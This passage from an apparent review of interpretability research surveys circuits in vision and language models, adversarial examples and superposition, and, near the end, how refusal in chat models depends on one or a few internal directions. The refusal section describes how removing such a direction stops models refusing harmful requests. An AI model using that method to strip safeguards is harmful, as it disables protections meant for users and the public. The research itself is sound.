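Computing relevance at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels partly solves this problem. Different channels of a deep layer often respond to different concepts, so relevance there can distinguish color from texture even if they cover the same part of the image. Delzer and Bender used hidden-layer relevance maps in their tests. These maps are closer to the computation, but they still show calculated scores, and the method doesn't intervene on anything.

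The editing tests intervene on the picture rather than inside the classifier. They show that the padding affects the "aeroplane" score, but not whether it does so through components specific to padding or through ones that respond to any expanse of sky. To find out, one would have to ablate the components that carry the relevance from the padding, then the ones for wings and fuselage, and see whether each ablation removes the label from only one group of aeroplane pictures.

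Researchers can study this question with the method in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which finds circuits in vision transformers. These models process images much as language models process text. The paper defines a class circuit as one that preserves the network's performance on a varied set of images that the network correctly assigns to a class, and tests this by replacing activations. Because the images are chosen to be varied, a single circuit for "aeroplane" could mix several mechanisms. Researchers would therefore need to extract a circuit from each cluster of images and run the other clusters' images through it.

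### The label without the object

A visible tag on the sports car made the classifier label it "horse". An adversarial image also gets a wrong label, but because of a change that people can barely see or can't see at all. The attacker adds a perturbation *δ* to an image *x*, keeping its size below a limit *ε*, so that the classifier gives *x* + *δ* a different label. In the most common attack, projected gradient descent, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings the total change back within the limit, and repeats these steps.

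Researchers have proposed many explanations for why this works. In an influential 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues suggested that images contain patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can destroy or fake. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only to be accurate can improve by using them.

The most striking evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" came from training networks on wrong labels. The researchers would, for example, perturb a picture of a dog so that a network labeled it a cat, then add it to a training set with the label "cat". A new network trained on many such pictures, all mislabeled to a human eye, still learned to label ordinary pictures correctly. This would be hard to explain if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

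A newer explanation starts from the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons. The directions of the features then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. If **v**_j is the direction of feature *j* and *a_j* is how strongly the feature is present, then reading off the feature from an activation **h** gives

**v**_j · **h** = *a_j* + Σ_{i≠j} *a_i* (**v**_j · **v**_i)

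The sum on the right is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, so the network can learn to ignore readings below some threshold. An attacker can make it large. Suppose the "monkey" feature overlaps with 20 others by 0.1 each and the network ignores readings below 0.5. Raising each of the 20 by only 0.3 gives a monkey reading of 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the network detects a monkey even though the monkey feature itself is absent.

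Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Networks pack in more features when each one occurs rarely, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip at the point where features settled into opposite pairs. Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition.

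In ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, Gorton and Lewis could test whether superposition changes with robustness, but not the reverse, because no one knows how to adjust superposition in a real network. They took versions that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. The more robust the network, the more accurately a sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents could rebuild its activations. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since they can't think of another change that would have the same effect. This evidence is indirect, and adversarial training could change the activations in ways nobody has thought of.

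Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. Their small networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it, and had to name the class with the most evidence. The best perturbation for turning class *j* into class *k* is then

*δ* ∝ W_eᵀ(**w**_k − **w**_j)

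where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and **w**_k is the direction from which the network reads class *k*. Each part of the input changes in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

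The theory also explains why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another. When the features in the training data were independent, different networks arranged them differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. That rose to 98 percent when the researchers correlated the features in a way that forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, with a narrow layer just before the output, to sort ordinary photographs into ten classes. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", roughly as predicted from the overlap between those classes' directions. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional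 network also classified only 59 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 89 percent for the ten-dimensional one.

So attacks still succeed when a network has enough room to keep its classes apart, but overlap between the final class directions explains little about them. Interference in earlier layers might explain more, but Stevinson and colleagues mostly leave those layers to future work. They found a strong correlation without any narrow layer when heavy regularization during training had reduced the number of dimensions the network used. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

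### A different mechanism, or the normal one misused?

The two explanations imply different mechanisms. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a picture of a panda that a network labels a monkey contains a faint pattern also found in real pictures of monkeys, and the network responds to that pattern through its normal mechanism. If the label comes from interference, a combination of other features that ordinary images would not produce activates the "monkey" feature without its usual causes. The early part of the computation is then abnormal, even if everything after the "monkey" feature proceeds as usual.

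The explanations may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from mislabeled adversarial images because the perturbations consist of useful features that interfere with one another. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's fragility depends on how the network represents it, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for each image's datapath, the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's prediction for that image. They compared three images in the 101-layer network ResNet-101: a normal panda, the same panda with a perturbation that made the network label it a guenon monkey, and a real guenon.

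The perturbed panda's datapath started close to the normal panda's, then moved away and eventually merged with the monkey's. An expert on adversarial attacks traced both changes back through the layers. An early filter for black-white boundaries did not respond to the outline of the panda's ear, so a later filter for ears and eyes did not respond either. A filter for animal eyes responded to something in the top right corner, which caused a filter for monkey faces to respond too. In a second case, the network labeled a cannon a racket. Filters for the cannon's wheel did not respond, while filters for a racket's net and its throat, the part between the head and the handle, responded to streaks on the ground and to the gun mount.

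Both cases look like separate routes into a shared later stage. But the expert chose them from a set of 1,000 images and interpreted the filters by eye, without ablating them. The method also somewhat favors this result, because it is biased toward datapaths that share components. In a test on 100 classes, Cao and colleagues looked for a strict version of the pattern, in which the perturbed image moves steadily toward the wrong class over the last eight layers. They found it in only about 4 percent of comparisons with the most similar image from that class, though they might have found more with a looser criterion. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) builds a detector on a similar idea, that adversarial images should resemble the wrong class only in the last layers, but presents this as an expectation.

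Gorton and Lewis's results suggest that the merger is incomplete. They counted active sparse autoencoder latents in ResNet18 on 100,000 clean images and on adversarial ones. After the first group of layers, the average was 33 for clean images and 42 for images attacked by projected gradient descent. After the last group, the averages were 126 and 351. If the perturbed panda ended up in the same state as a real monkey, it would not activate extra latents. The components that detect monkeys may be active in both images, but many others are also active in the perturbed one. A sparse autoencoder might also need more latents for any activation unlike those it learned from. The surplus is therefore better evidence that the state is unusual than that interference caused it. A simpler attack that changes the image in a single step left the count in the last group almost unchanged, at 128.

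The answer may also depend on how one chooses the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two circuits for a photograph of a bird, one tested on a sample of inputs and one proven to hold up under small perturbations. In one layer, the circuits share three filters, and the provably robust circuit has a fourth. Someone who had seen only the first circuit might mistake the fourth filter's role on a perturbed image for a new mechanism, even though the filter was already part of the network's response to birds.

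*Seeing Through Circuits* offers a more direct way to compare them. Besides class circuits, it extracts attack circuits from images that an attacker has corrupted, and estimates the direction in which the corruption shifts each component's activation. Removing these shifts only within the attack circuit is meant to restore normal behavior. The attack circuit could share components with the normal one. For the panda, the informative experiment would be to run images of real monkeys through the attack circuit and the perturbed panda image through the "monkey" circuit.

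## Does a language model solve one task with one circuit?

Much research on circuits in language models concerns small tasks with one correct next word. In indirect object identification, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In entity binding, it reads "The fan is in box E, the tie is in box F. Box E contains the" and should continue with "fan".

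To find a circuit for such a task, researchers usually collect a few hundred prompts, calculate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, average these attribution scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This procedure returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts completely differently from the rest.

### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing addition and box prompts. As described earlier, the circuit found from this mixture was faithful to both tasks, although neither task's own circuit worked on the other task. The mixed circuit's connections suggest that it was largely the two single-task circuits added together, rather than one mechanism serving both tasks. Of these connections, 28 percent appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55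 percent only in the box circuit, and 2 percent in neither.

In GPT-2 small, a circuit for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeating list of names, scored −0.47 on indirect object identification, worse than switching everything off. A circuit found using an even mix of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each. Once indirect object prompts reached 40 percent of the mix, the mixed circuit did as well on them as a circuit found for that task alone.

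The effect depends on the method. When the researchers used a cruder estimate of the attribution scores, the mixture of addition and boxes produced a circuit that effectively handled just addition, scoring 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on boxes.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Researchers are more likely to study a single task that contains several mechanisms than to mix two tasks, such as addition and the box task, by accident. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 versions of four tasks and looked for a separate circuit in each version. Some versions of the indirect object task replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", or had three people instead of two. The box prompts varied in the length of the list and the position of the object being asked about. The addition prompts used either symbols or words.

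For each version, the researchers found a circuit from 600 prompts and kept the top 5 percent of the model's connections. They then ran each circuit on 200 test prompts from every other version that differed in the same respect, and used the noise floors described earlier to decide which transfers had failed. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 136 pairs:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
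|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

All the sequence-completion pairs transfer both ways, so changing a prompt doesn't always change the circuit. The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them compare names with letters, one in each of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit.

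A few of the seven are borderline. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the eighth place in a list of boxes fell short on the fourth place by 5.9 percentage points, just over the noise floor of 5.3. These floors are probably too low, as explained earlier, so that result might not replicate. The comparison of names and letters is more reliable in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, where both shortfalls are about three times the floor or more.

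The overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for sums in symbols and sums in words have a Jaccard overlap of 0.35, yet each, when tested on the other's version of the task, scores within about three points of that version's own circuit. The seven pairs that fail in both directions overlap by 0.30 to 0.48. Two circuits from separate halves of the same version overlap by 0.58, so the median of 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way is close to what resampling alone would produce.

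### Two mechanisms, or one that contains the other?

In almost two thirds of the pairs, the circuit for one version also works on the other, but not vice versa. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, as when a long list requires everything a short list does and more, or that two distinct mechanisms may share some parts.

A more mundane explanation is that one of the circuits is incomplete. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts and 0.44 on lists of eight. The circuit for lists of eight scores 1.06 on its own prompts and 1.55 on lists of three. By the researchers' criterion, transfer works in one direction only. But the first circuit recovers about the same modest share of the model's performance on both list lengths, so the longer lists may just have produced a better circuit for a single mechanism. Two pairs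 transfer only one way because of shortfalls of about three points, which are too small to be much evidence about mechanism.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first place in a list scores 0.80 on questions about the first place and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuit for the eighth place scores 0.93 on questions about the eighth place and 1.22 on questions about the first. The eighth-place circuit therefore includes enough to answer questions about the first place, but the first-place circuit lacks something needed to answer questions about the eighth.

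Comparing the two circuits can't show whether one mechanism contains the other. Each circuit has 5 percent of the model's connections, so neither can strictly contain the other. Their overlap of 0.41 means they share 58 percent of their connections, but many of the connections they don't share may be unnecessary. A better test would be to take the eighth-place circuit, switch off everything it doesn't share with the first-place circuit, and run both kinds of question through what remains. If the first-place questions still work and the eighth-place ones fail, one mechanism probably contains the other. If both fail, the eighth-place circuit was relying on connections outside the first-place circuit to answer first-place questions.

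There may also be no sharp boundary between places in the list that share a circuit and places that don't. Transfer from the first place weakens steadily with distance along the list. *Mixing Mechanisms*, discussed earlier, found that models recall paired items by combining three processes, one of which relies on position. If the proportions of such a mixture shift along the list, places will effectively share a circuit only when they are close together.

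### Sorting prompts without labels

Comparing versions only reveals differences that someone thought to test. Rai and colleagues therefore cluster prompts by attribution before they look for circuits. For each prompt, they list the connections that together carry 99 percent of the attribution and compress the list to 20 numbers. They then group the prompts with a standard clustering algorithm and find one circuit per group in the usual way.

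When the prompts came from a mixture of different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task, though the algorithm had no labels. The circuits from GPT-2's sequence clusters scored close to zero on almost all indirect object prompts, and those from its indirect object clusters did the same on almost all sequence prompts. Each circuit from a random group of prompts worked about equally well on both tasks.

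Within a task the results were more mixed. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers, the clusters separated the two versions well. All of the indirect object prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the box prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50 percent under random assignment. The clusters' circuits divided clearly by version in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth. Random groups produced such a division in two pairs.

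The researchers also had to set the number of groups to match the versions they had written, because the algorithm's own rule chose a median of ten groups where there were two or three versions. Someone investigating an unfamiliar behavior would not know the right number. Clusters can also reflect differences that hardly matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, they perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words, even though the circuits for the two are nearly interchangeable.

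### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging altogether and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They start from the way an attention head selects earlier tokens. For the current token *d* and an earlier token *s*, the head computes a score from the two activations *x_d* and *x_s* and a fixed matrix Ω, which one can split into pairs of directions *u_k* and *v_k*:

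score = *x_d*ᵀ Ω *x_s* = Σ_k *σ_k* (*u_k · x_d*)(*v_k · x_s*)

A pair contributes a lot if the current activation points along *u_k* and the earlier one along *v_k*. Both activations are sums of what earlier components added, so the researchers can calculate how much each component contributed along each direction. They call these contributions signals. To find which signals matter, they remove the strongest ones one by one until the head no longer attends to the token, then repeat the procedure for any attention heads that supplied those signals. This produces a map of the components the model used on one prompt and the signals that passed between them.

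The researchers traced circuits for indirect object prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The answer comes first in one order ("Mary and John", then "John gave") and second in the other ("John and Mary", then "John gave"). GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no visible grouping by wording. Pythia-160M is similar in size, but its circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording. Because the same procedure grouped the two models' circuits differently, the split by name order in GPT-2 is probably not an artifact of the comparison method.

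GPT-2's two circuits both use an attention head in layer 9 that copies a name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. For "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair", and the layer-9 head attends to the marked name. That signal would lead the head to the wrong name on prompts where the answer comes first. On those prompts, the head receives more general signals about repeated and parallel structure.

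This looks like separate routes into a shared later stage. It also fits the transfer scores Rai and colleagues report for GPT-2 small, which differ sharply by direction. On prompts with the answer first, the circuit for answer-second prompts scored 0.55, almost as high as the 0.59 scored by those prompts' own circuit. On prompts with the answer second, the circuit for answer-first prompts scored only 0.52, compared with 0.85 for their own circuit.

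The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote them from texts that strongly activate each signal, and another test checked whether the descriptions distinguished those texts from random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the signals passed, compared with 31 percent in Google's larger Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues then gave a multilingual model, mGPT, the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused many of its components across languages, as earlier studies had found. The signals between components were partly shared and partly specific to a language, so a researcher who looked only at components would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism was the same in every language. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others. The distance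 between two languages' circuits correlated with the languages' grammatical distance (0.83) and with how distantly they are related (0.88), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### Several rules at once

Some tasks may involve many partial mechanisms instead of two or three complete ones. Rai and colleagues cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), in which Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" and not with one general algorithm. For example, a heuristic might favor answers that end in 5 when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and contribute nothing to other sums.

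If a model uses different heuristics for different sums, addition is a case of mechanistic heterogeneity. The near-perfect transfer between versions of addition is not evidence against this, because those versions changed the phrasing or the number of terms, not the kind of numbers, and each circuit came from an average over 600 prompts. Testing for different heuristics would require grouping sums by their digits.

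For pronoun choice, researchers proposed the candidate mechanisms in advance. Suppose a text refers to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and then mentions the technician again, with a blank for the pronoun. A model could retrieve the pronoun used for the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow the stereotype that technicians are men. These mechanisms give "they", "she" and "he" respectively, so the answer shows which mechanism determined it. If the text had called the technician "he" and left out the customer, all three would give "he", and the output wouldn't distinguish between them.

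Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for all three candidates. For each one, they searched for a part of the activation that carries it, copied that part from the model's run on one text into its run on another, and checked whether the pronoun changed as predicted. They found such a part for all three candidates in each of six models. At the best layer, the pronoun changed as predicted in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the candidate.

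There may be fewer than three separate mechanisms. The part that carried recency behaved differently from the other two, but the parts for the technician's stated pronoun and for the stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same tests. Both link a pronoun to an occupation, and the model may retrieve the two links in much the same way.

The researchers also fitted a weighted combination of the three to each of ten models and report that it accounts for 91 to 99.5 percent of behavior. This figure measures how similar the predicted probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" are to the model's actual probabilities, and it is less impressive than it sounds because simpler combinations do nearly as well. In the smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, the stereotype alone scored 0.991, compared with 0.995 for all three. Leaving out the technician's stated pronoun made no difference or improved the score in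 four of the ten models.

Ablations give better evidence that the mechanisms compete. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 attention heads that carry the pronoun linked to the occupation lowered accuracy from 94 to 16 percent, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head that helps repeat the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent. These tests used only 50 texts each, but the effects are large. Both mechanisms seem to be active on the same text, and the one that determines the answer varies between models and presumably between texts.

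### Evidence for shared mechanisms

A model can behave differently on different prompts without using different mechanisms. A person can ask for a capital city with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). When Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words in several ways, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four.

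They traced much of this variation to shared components. Some attention heads produce outputs that name the task when translated directly into words. One head in Llama-3.1-8B produces "cities" and "towns" for both prompts about Japan, and "companies" when the prompt asks who makes a product. The researchers identified such heads in 17 simple tasks, separately for prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. On average, the two prompt styles shared 73 percent of these heads.

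The heads' outputs for instructions and for examples are also interchangeable, which is more convincing evidence than the overlap alone. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts of one style and inserted the result into the bare prompt "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Accuracy rose by a similar amount whether the outputs came from instructions or from examples. Outputs from prompts about currencies did not have this effect.

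On this account, prompts fail because they activate the shared heads too weakly. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, and amplifying the heads corrected some of the failures. A second task can also interfere. The examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" could suggest either naming a product's maker or naming its country. Given these examples, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge" for the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. Such ambiguous prompts activated the heads for the intended task less strongly and those for the competing task more strongly.

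The account is partial. Activating the heads recovered from 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task. The method can only find heads whose outputs translate into words, and a head qualified if just one of its top ten words fit the task on a tenth of the prompts. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier studies of a different kind of task representation, for which instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads. A model may well use both shared and separate components to specify a task.

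Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found common structure across six language models, from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Schiffman looked for an "algorithmic core", a small set of directions in which activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. The set is sufficient for a task if the model still performs well when only those directions remain, and necessary if removing them brings performance close to chance.

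The core in each model for choosing between singular and plural verbs was a single direction in a late layer. When only that direction was kept, the models still preferred plural verbs more after plural subjects than after singular ones (AUROC of at least 0.91), but when it was removed, the AUROC was at most 0.25. Reversing the direction made the models choose the wrong form. After "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal cut the probability of "is" from 51 to 1 percent and raised that of "are" from 6 to 75 percent. The reversal also affected other verbs, and one model wrote "all men is created equal".

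A single direction can't carry two independent signals, whereas a circuit with thousands of connections can combine two mechanisms without anyone noticing. Verb agreement is therefore the best evidence here for a common mechanism, at least at that stage. The same intervention had little effect in early layers, so models could still recognize the subject in several ways before representing the result along this direction.

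For indirect object identification, a core at the last token was sufficient but not necessary, so Schiffman looked for a pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Retaining only these dimensions preserved the behavior almost perfectly on new names and sentence structures (AUROC above 0.99), and removing them reduced the AUROC to between 0.53 and 0.69. When Schiffman altered the first core, a linear formula predicted much of the change in the second. A formula taken from another model predicted 60 percent of the change on average, compared with 77 percent for the model's own formula.

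There are two ways GPT-2 small could have a common core even if its circuits divide by name order. The circuits for the two orders may work the same way at these two tokens but use different signals in between. Or the core may be a mixture that contains a separate signal for each order. Schiffman extracted it from pairs of prompts that differed in which name was repeated, so both orders were present, and its dozens of dimensions could hold both signals. One could check by extracting a core from prompts with one name order and testing it on prompts with the other. Similarity between models doesn't settle the question, because two models could both contain the same two mechanisms.

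### What published circuits leave out

Averages can also hide the prompts on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits on their worst cases. One was the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Another predicted which number could end a span of years ("The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17"), and the third predicted the next argument in a description of a computer program.

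For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 test prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For all million pairs, they measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The indirect object circuit had an average divergence of 5.2 and a maximum of 14.6. The circuit for years came closer to the full model, with an average of 2.1 and a maximum of 5.3, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

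Many of the prompts on which the indirect object circuit did worst involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggested that components outside the circuit are normally inactive but respond to romantic objects, though they did not look for these components. If they are right, GPT-2 small uses an additional mechanism on a small class of ordinary sentences, and its effect would barely show up in an average over all sentences. The failures of the program circuit are harder to interpret because they may reflect the ablation more than how the model handles the original prompts. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which contained an argument called "file", and the circuit then predicted "file".

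*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four indirect object circuits reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes. When the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with average activations, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97 to 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11 to 42 percent of those it got wrong. The original hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 but reproduced only 15 percent of the model's errors, and it gave the right answer on the rest.

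Zhang and colleagues largely recovered the missing computations by restoring attention heads to the hand-made circuit at particular tokens, with 63 additions in all. The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. The extended circuit reproduced 75 percent of these errors, compared with 14 percent for the hand-made circuit, and lost only 0.4 points on the correct answers. Adding the same number of heads at random did not work as well. In one traced example, the restored heads changed what the name-copying heads attended to, so the circuit gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

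The model may use one mechanism when it is right and another when it is wrong. Or it may use one mechanism throughout, with the heads omitted from the published circuit contributing a little to every prompt and changing the answer only when the two names are nearly tied. To test the second explanation, the researchers compared errors with correct answers where the decision was equally close. For some multiple-choice science questions, this removed most of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors. With Llama-3.1-8B and a circuit of 2 percent of the connections, agreement on correct answers fell from 80 to 47 percent when they counted only close decisions, below the 55 percent for errors. For the indirect object task, the gap sometimes shrank but remained in every circuit, so close decisions probably don't fully explain it.

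### Why training might keep several solutions or merge them

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and many internal arrangements give the same outputs. Weight decay, a common training rule that continually shrinks a network's weights, partly determines which of these arrangements remain. Schiffman argues that it can increase the number of spare mechanisms, although one might expect it to eliminate them.

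Suppose a network can solve a task in several equally valid ways and uses solution *k* with strength *α_k*. Each unit of strength adds *ψ_k* to the lead of the right answer, which has to reach some margin *δ*. If the solutions use separate weights, weight decay favors the strengths that

minimize Σ_k *α_k*² while keeping Σ_k *α_k ψ_k* ≥ *δ*

If two solutions are equally useful and their strengths must add up to 1, relying on only one gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using each at half strength gives (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model uses every available solution in proportion to how much it helps.

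Schiffman tested this on small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. They can do this by representing numbers as rotations around a circle, and any one of 26 kinds of rotation would be enough. With continued weight decay, the networks' cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came to use nearly all 26 kinds. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed compact.

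These duplicates all run on every input, so they are redundant copies of one method, not heterogeneity in the sense used here. But they make heterogeneity harder to detect, because ablating one copy changes nothing.

The same small networks also provide evidence of merging. They first memorize their training examples and begin to solve new ones only much later, often abruptly. This transition is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network's internal complexity usually falls at this point, as if a compact rule had replaced a large collection of memorized answers. This makes sense if training penalizes the weights a network uses, because a single rule helps with every example that would otherwise need its own memorized answer.

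Few rules in language cover every case, which may be why partial solutions last longer there. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large models keep simple heuristics alongside their more general mechanisms. The pronoun task suggests how this could happen. If most technicians in the training texts are "he", the stereotype usually gives the right answer, and so does the mechanism that retrieves the stated pronoun. Training then does little to remove the stereotype, because the stereotype raises the error only on texts that contradict it.

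## Is refusal controlled by one internal direction?

In the best-known study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, has a single direction that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This is much simpler than one might expect. A refusal runs to several sentences and can have many grounds, so it could plausibly involve even more mechanisms than choosing a pronoun, which takes one word.

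### The case for one direction

To find the direction, the researchers subtracted each model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, at the same layer and token:

*r* = *μ*_harmful − *μ*_harmless

If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference in means would be (4, 0), since only the first coordinate separates the two sets. They then changed the activation *x* in one of two ways while the model ran:

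adding: *x*′ = *x* + *α r*

removing: *x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

Here *α* sets the strength and *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. Removal sets the activation's position along *r* to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to *r* unchanged, so (5, 2) would become (0, 2).

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones and barely changed their scores on most standard tests. The direction was therefore sufficient to produce refusals and necessary for the models' normal refusals. This is among the strongest evidence that one mechanism produces a broad behavior.

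The evidence for a single direction has some gaps, though. Subtracting two averages always gives exactly one direction, no matter how many mechanisms contributed to the averages. The two sets of requests also differed in both harmfulness and whether the model refused them, and later work suggests that models encode these separately. Arditi and colleagues presented the result as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents.

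A newer test supports the result for harmful requests. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control a behavior. They reasoned that control should improve as directions are added, up to the number the behavior requires, and then level off. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was almost as good as two, three or five. But more than one direction could fill that role. The researchers extracted directions in three ways, and in each model at least two of the three gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

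Training may explain why refusal is so concentrated. Models learn to refuse from example replies, many of which begin with the same words. Labunets (2026) showed in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that training on a reply pushes the last layer's activation toward the vector that raises the score of the reply's first token. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", all the examples push in much the same direction.

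Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a comparable share of the total. For the first tokens of the example refusals, it is

stable rank = 1 / *f*_max

where *f*_max is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. In a version of OLMo-2 with one billion parameters, more varied openings went with more varied activation changes, and removing a single direction then stopped fewer refusals. The single direction may therefore be partly a by-product of a stock apology. This evidence comes from one small model, and the changes that training caused matched the final refusal direction only in part.

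### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They began with a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing the replies to harmless ones.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Starting from perpendicular directions *b*_1 to *b_N*, they considered every combination

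*r* = *λ*_1 *b*_1 + … + *λ_N b_N*, with every *λ_i* ≥ 0

These combinations form a cone. In two dimensions it is a quarter of a plane, and in three it is shaped like the corner of a room. The *λ_i* can't be negative because a negative value could push the model away from refusal.

The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested each direction separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The effect weakened as the number of dimensions grew, because more of the sampled directions did little. This happened sooner in small models than in large ones, perhaps because large models have longer activations (5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model tested, 1,536 in the smallest) and so more room for distinct directions.

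A cone is compatible with a single mechanism. Suppose later layers decide whether to refuse from one score, *w · x*, where *w* is a fixed direction. Adding any vector *v* raises the score as long as *w · v* is positive. Removing a *v* of length 1 changes the score to

*w · x* − (*v · x*)(*w · v*)

so removal lowers the score for any *v* that points partly along both *x* and *w*. Several perpendicular directions can meet this condition at once. A model that reads refusal from a single line could therefore still have a whole cone of directions that affect it.

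### Perpendicular but not independent

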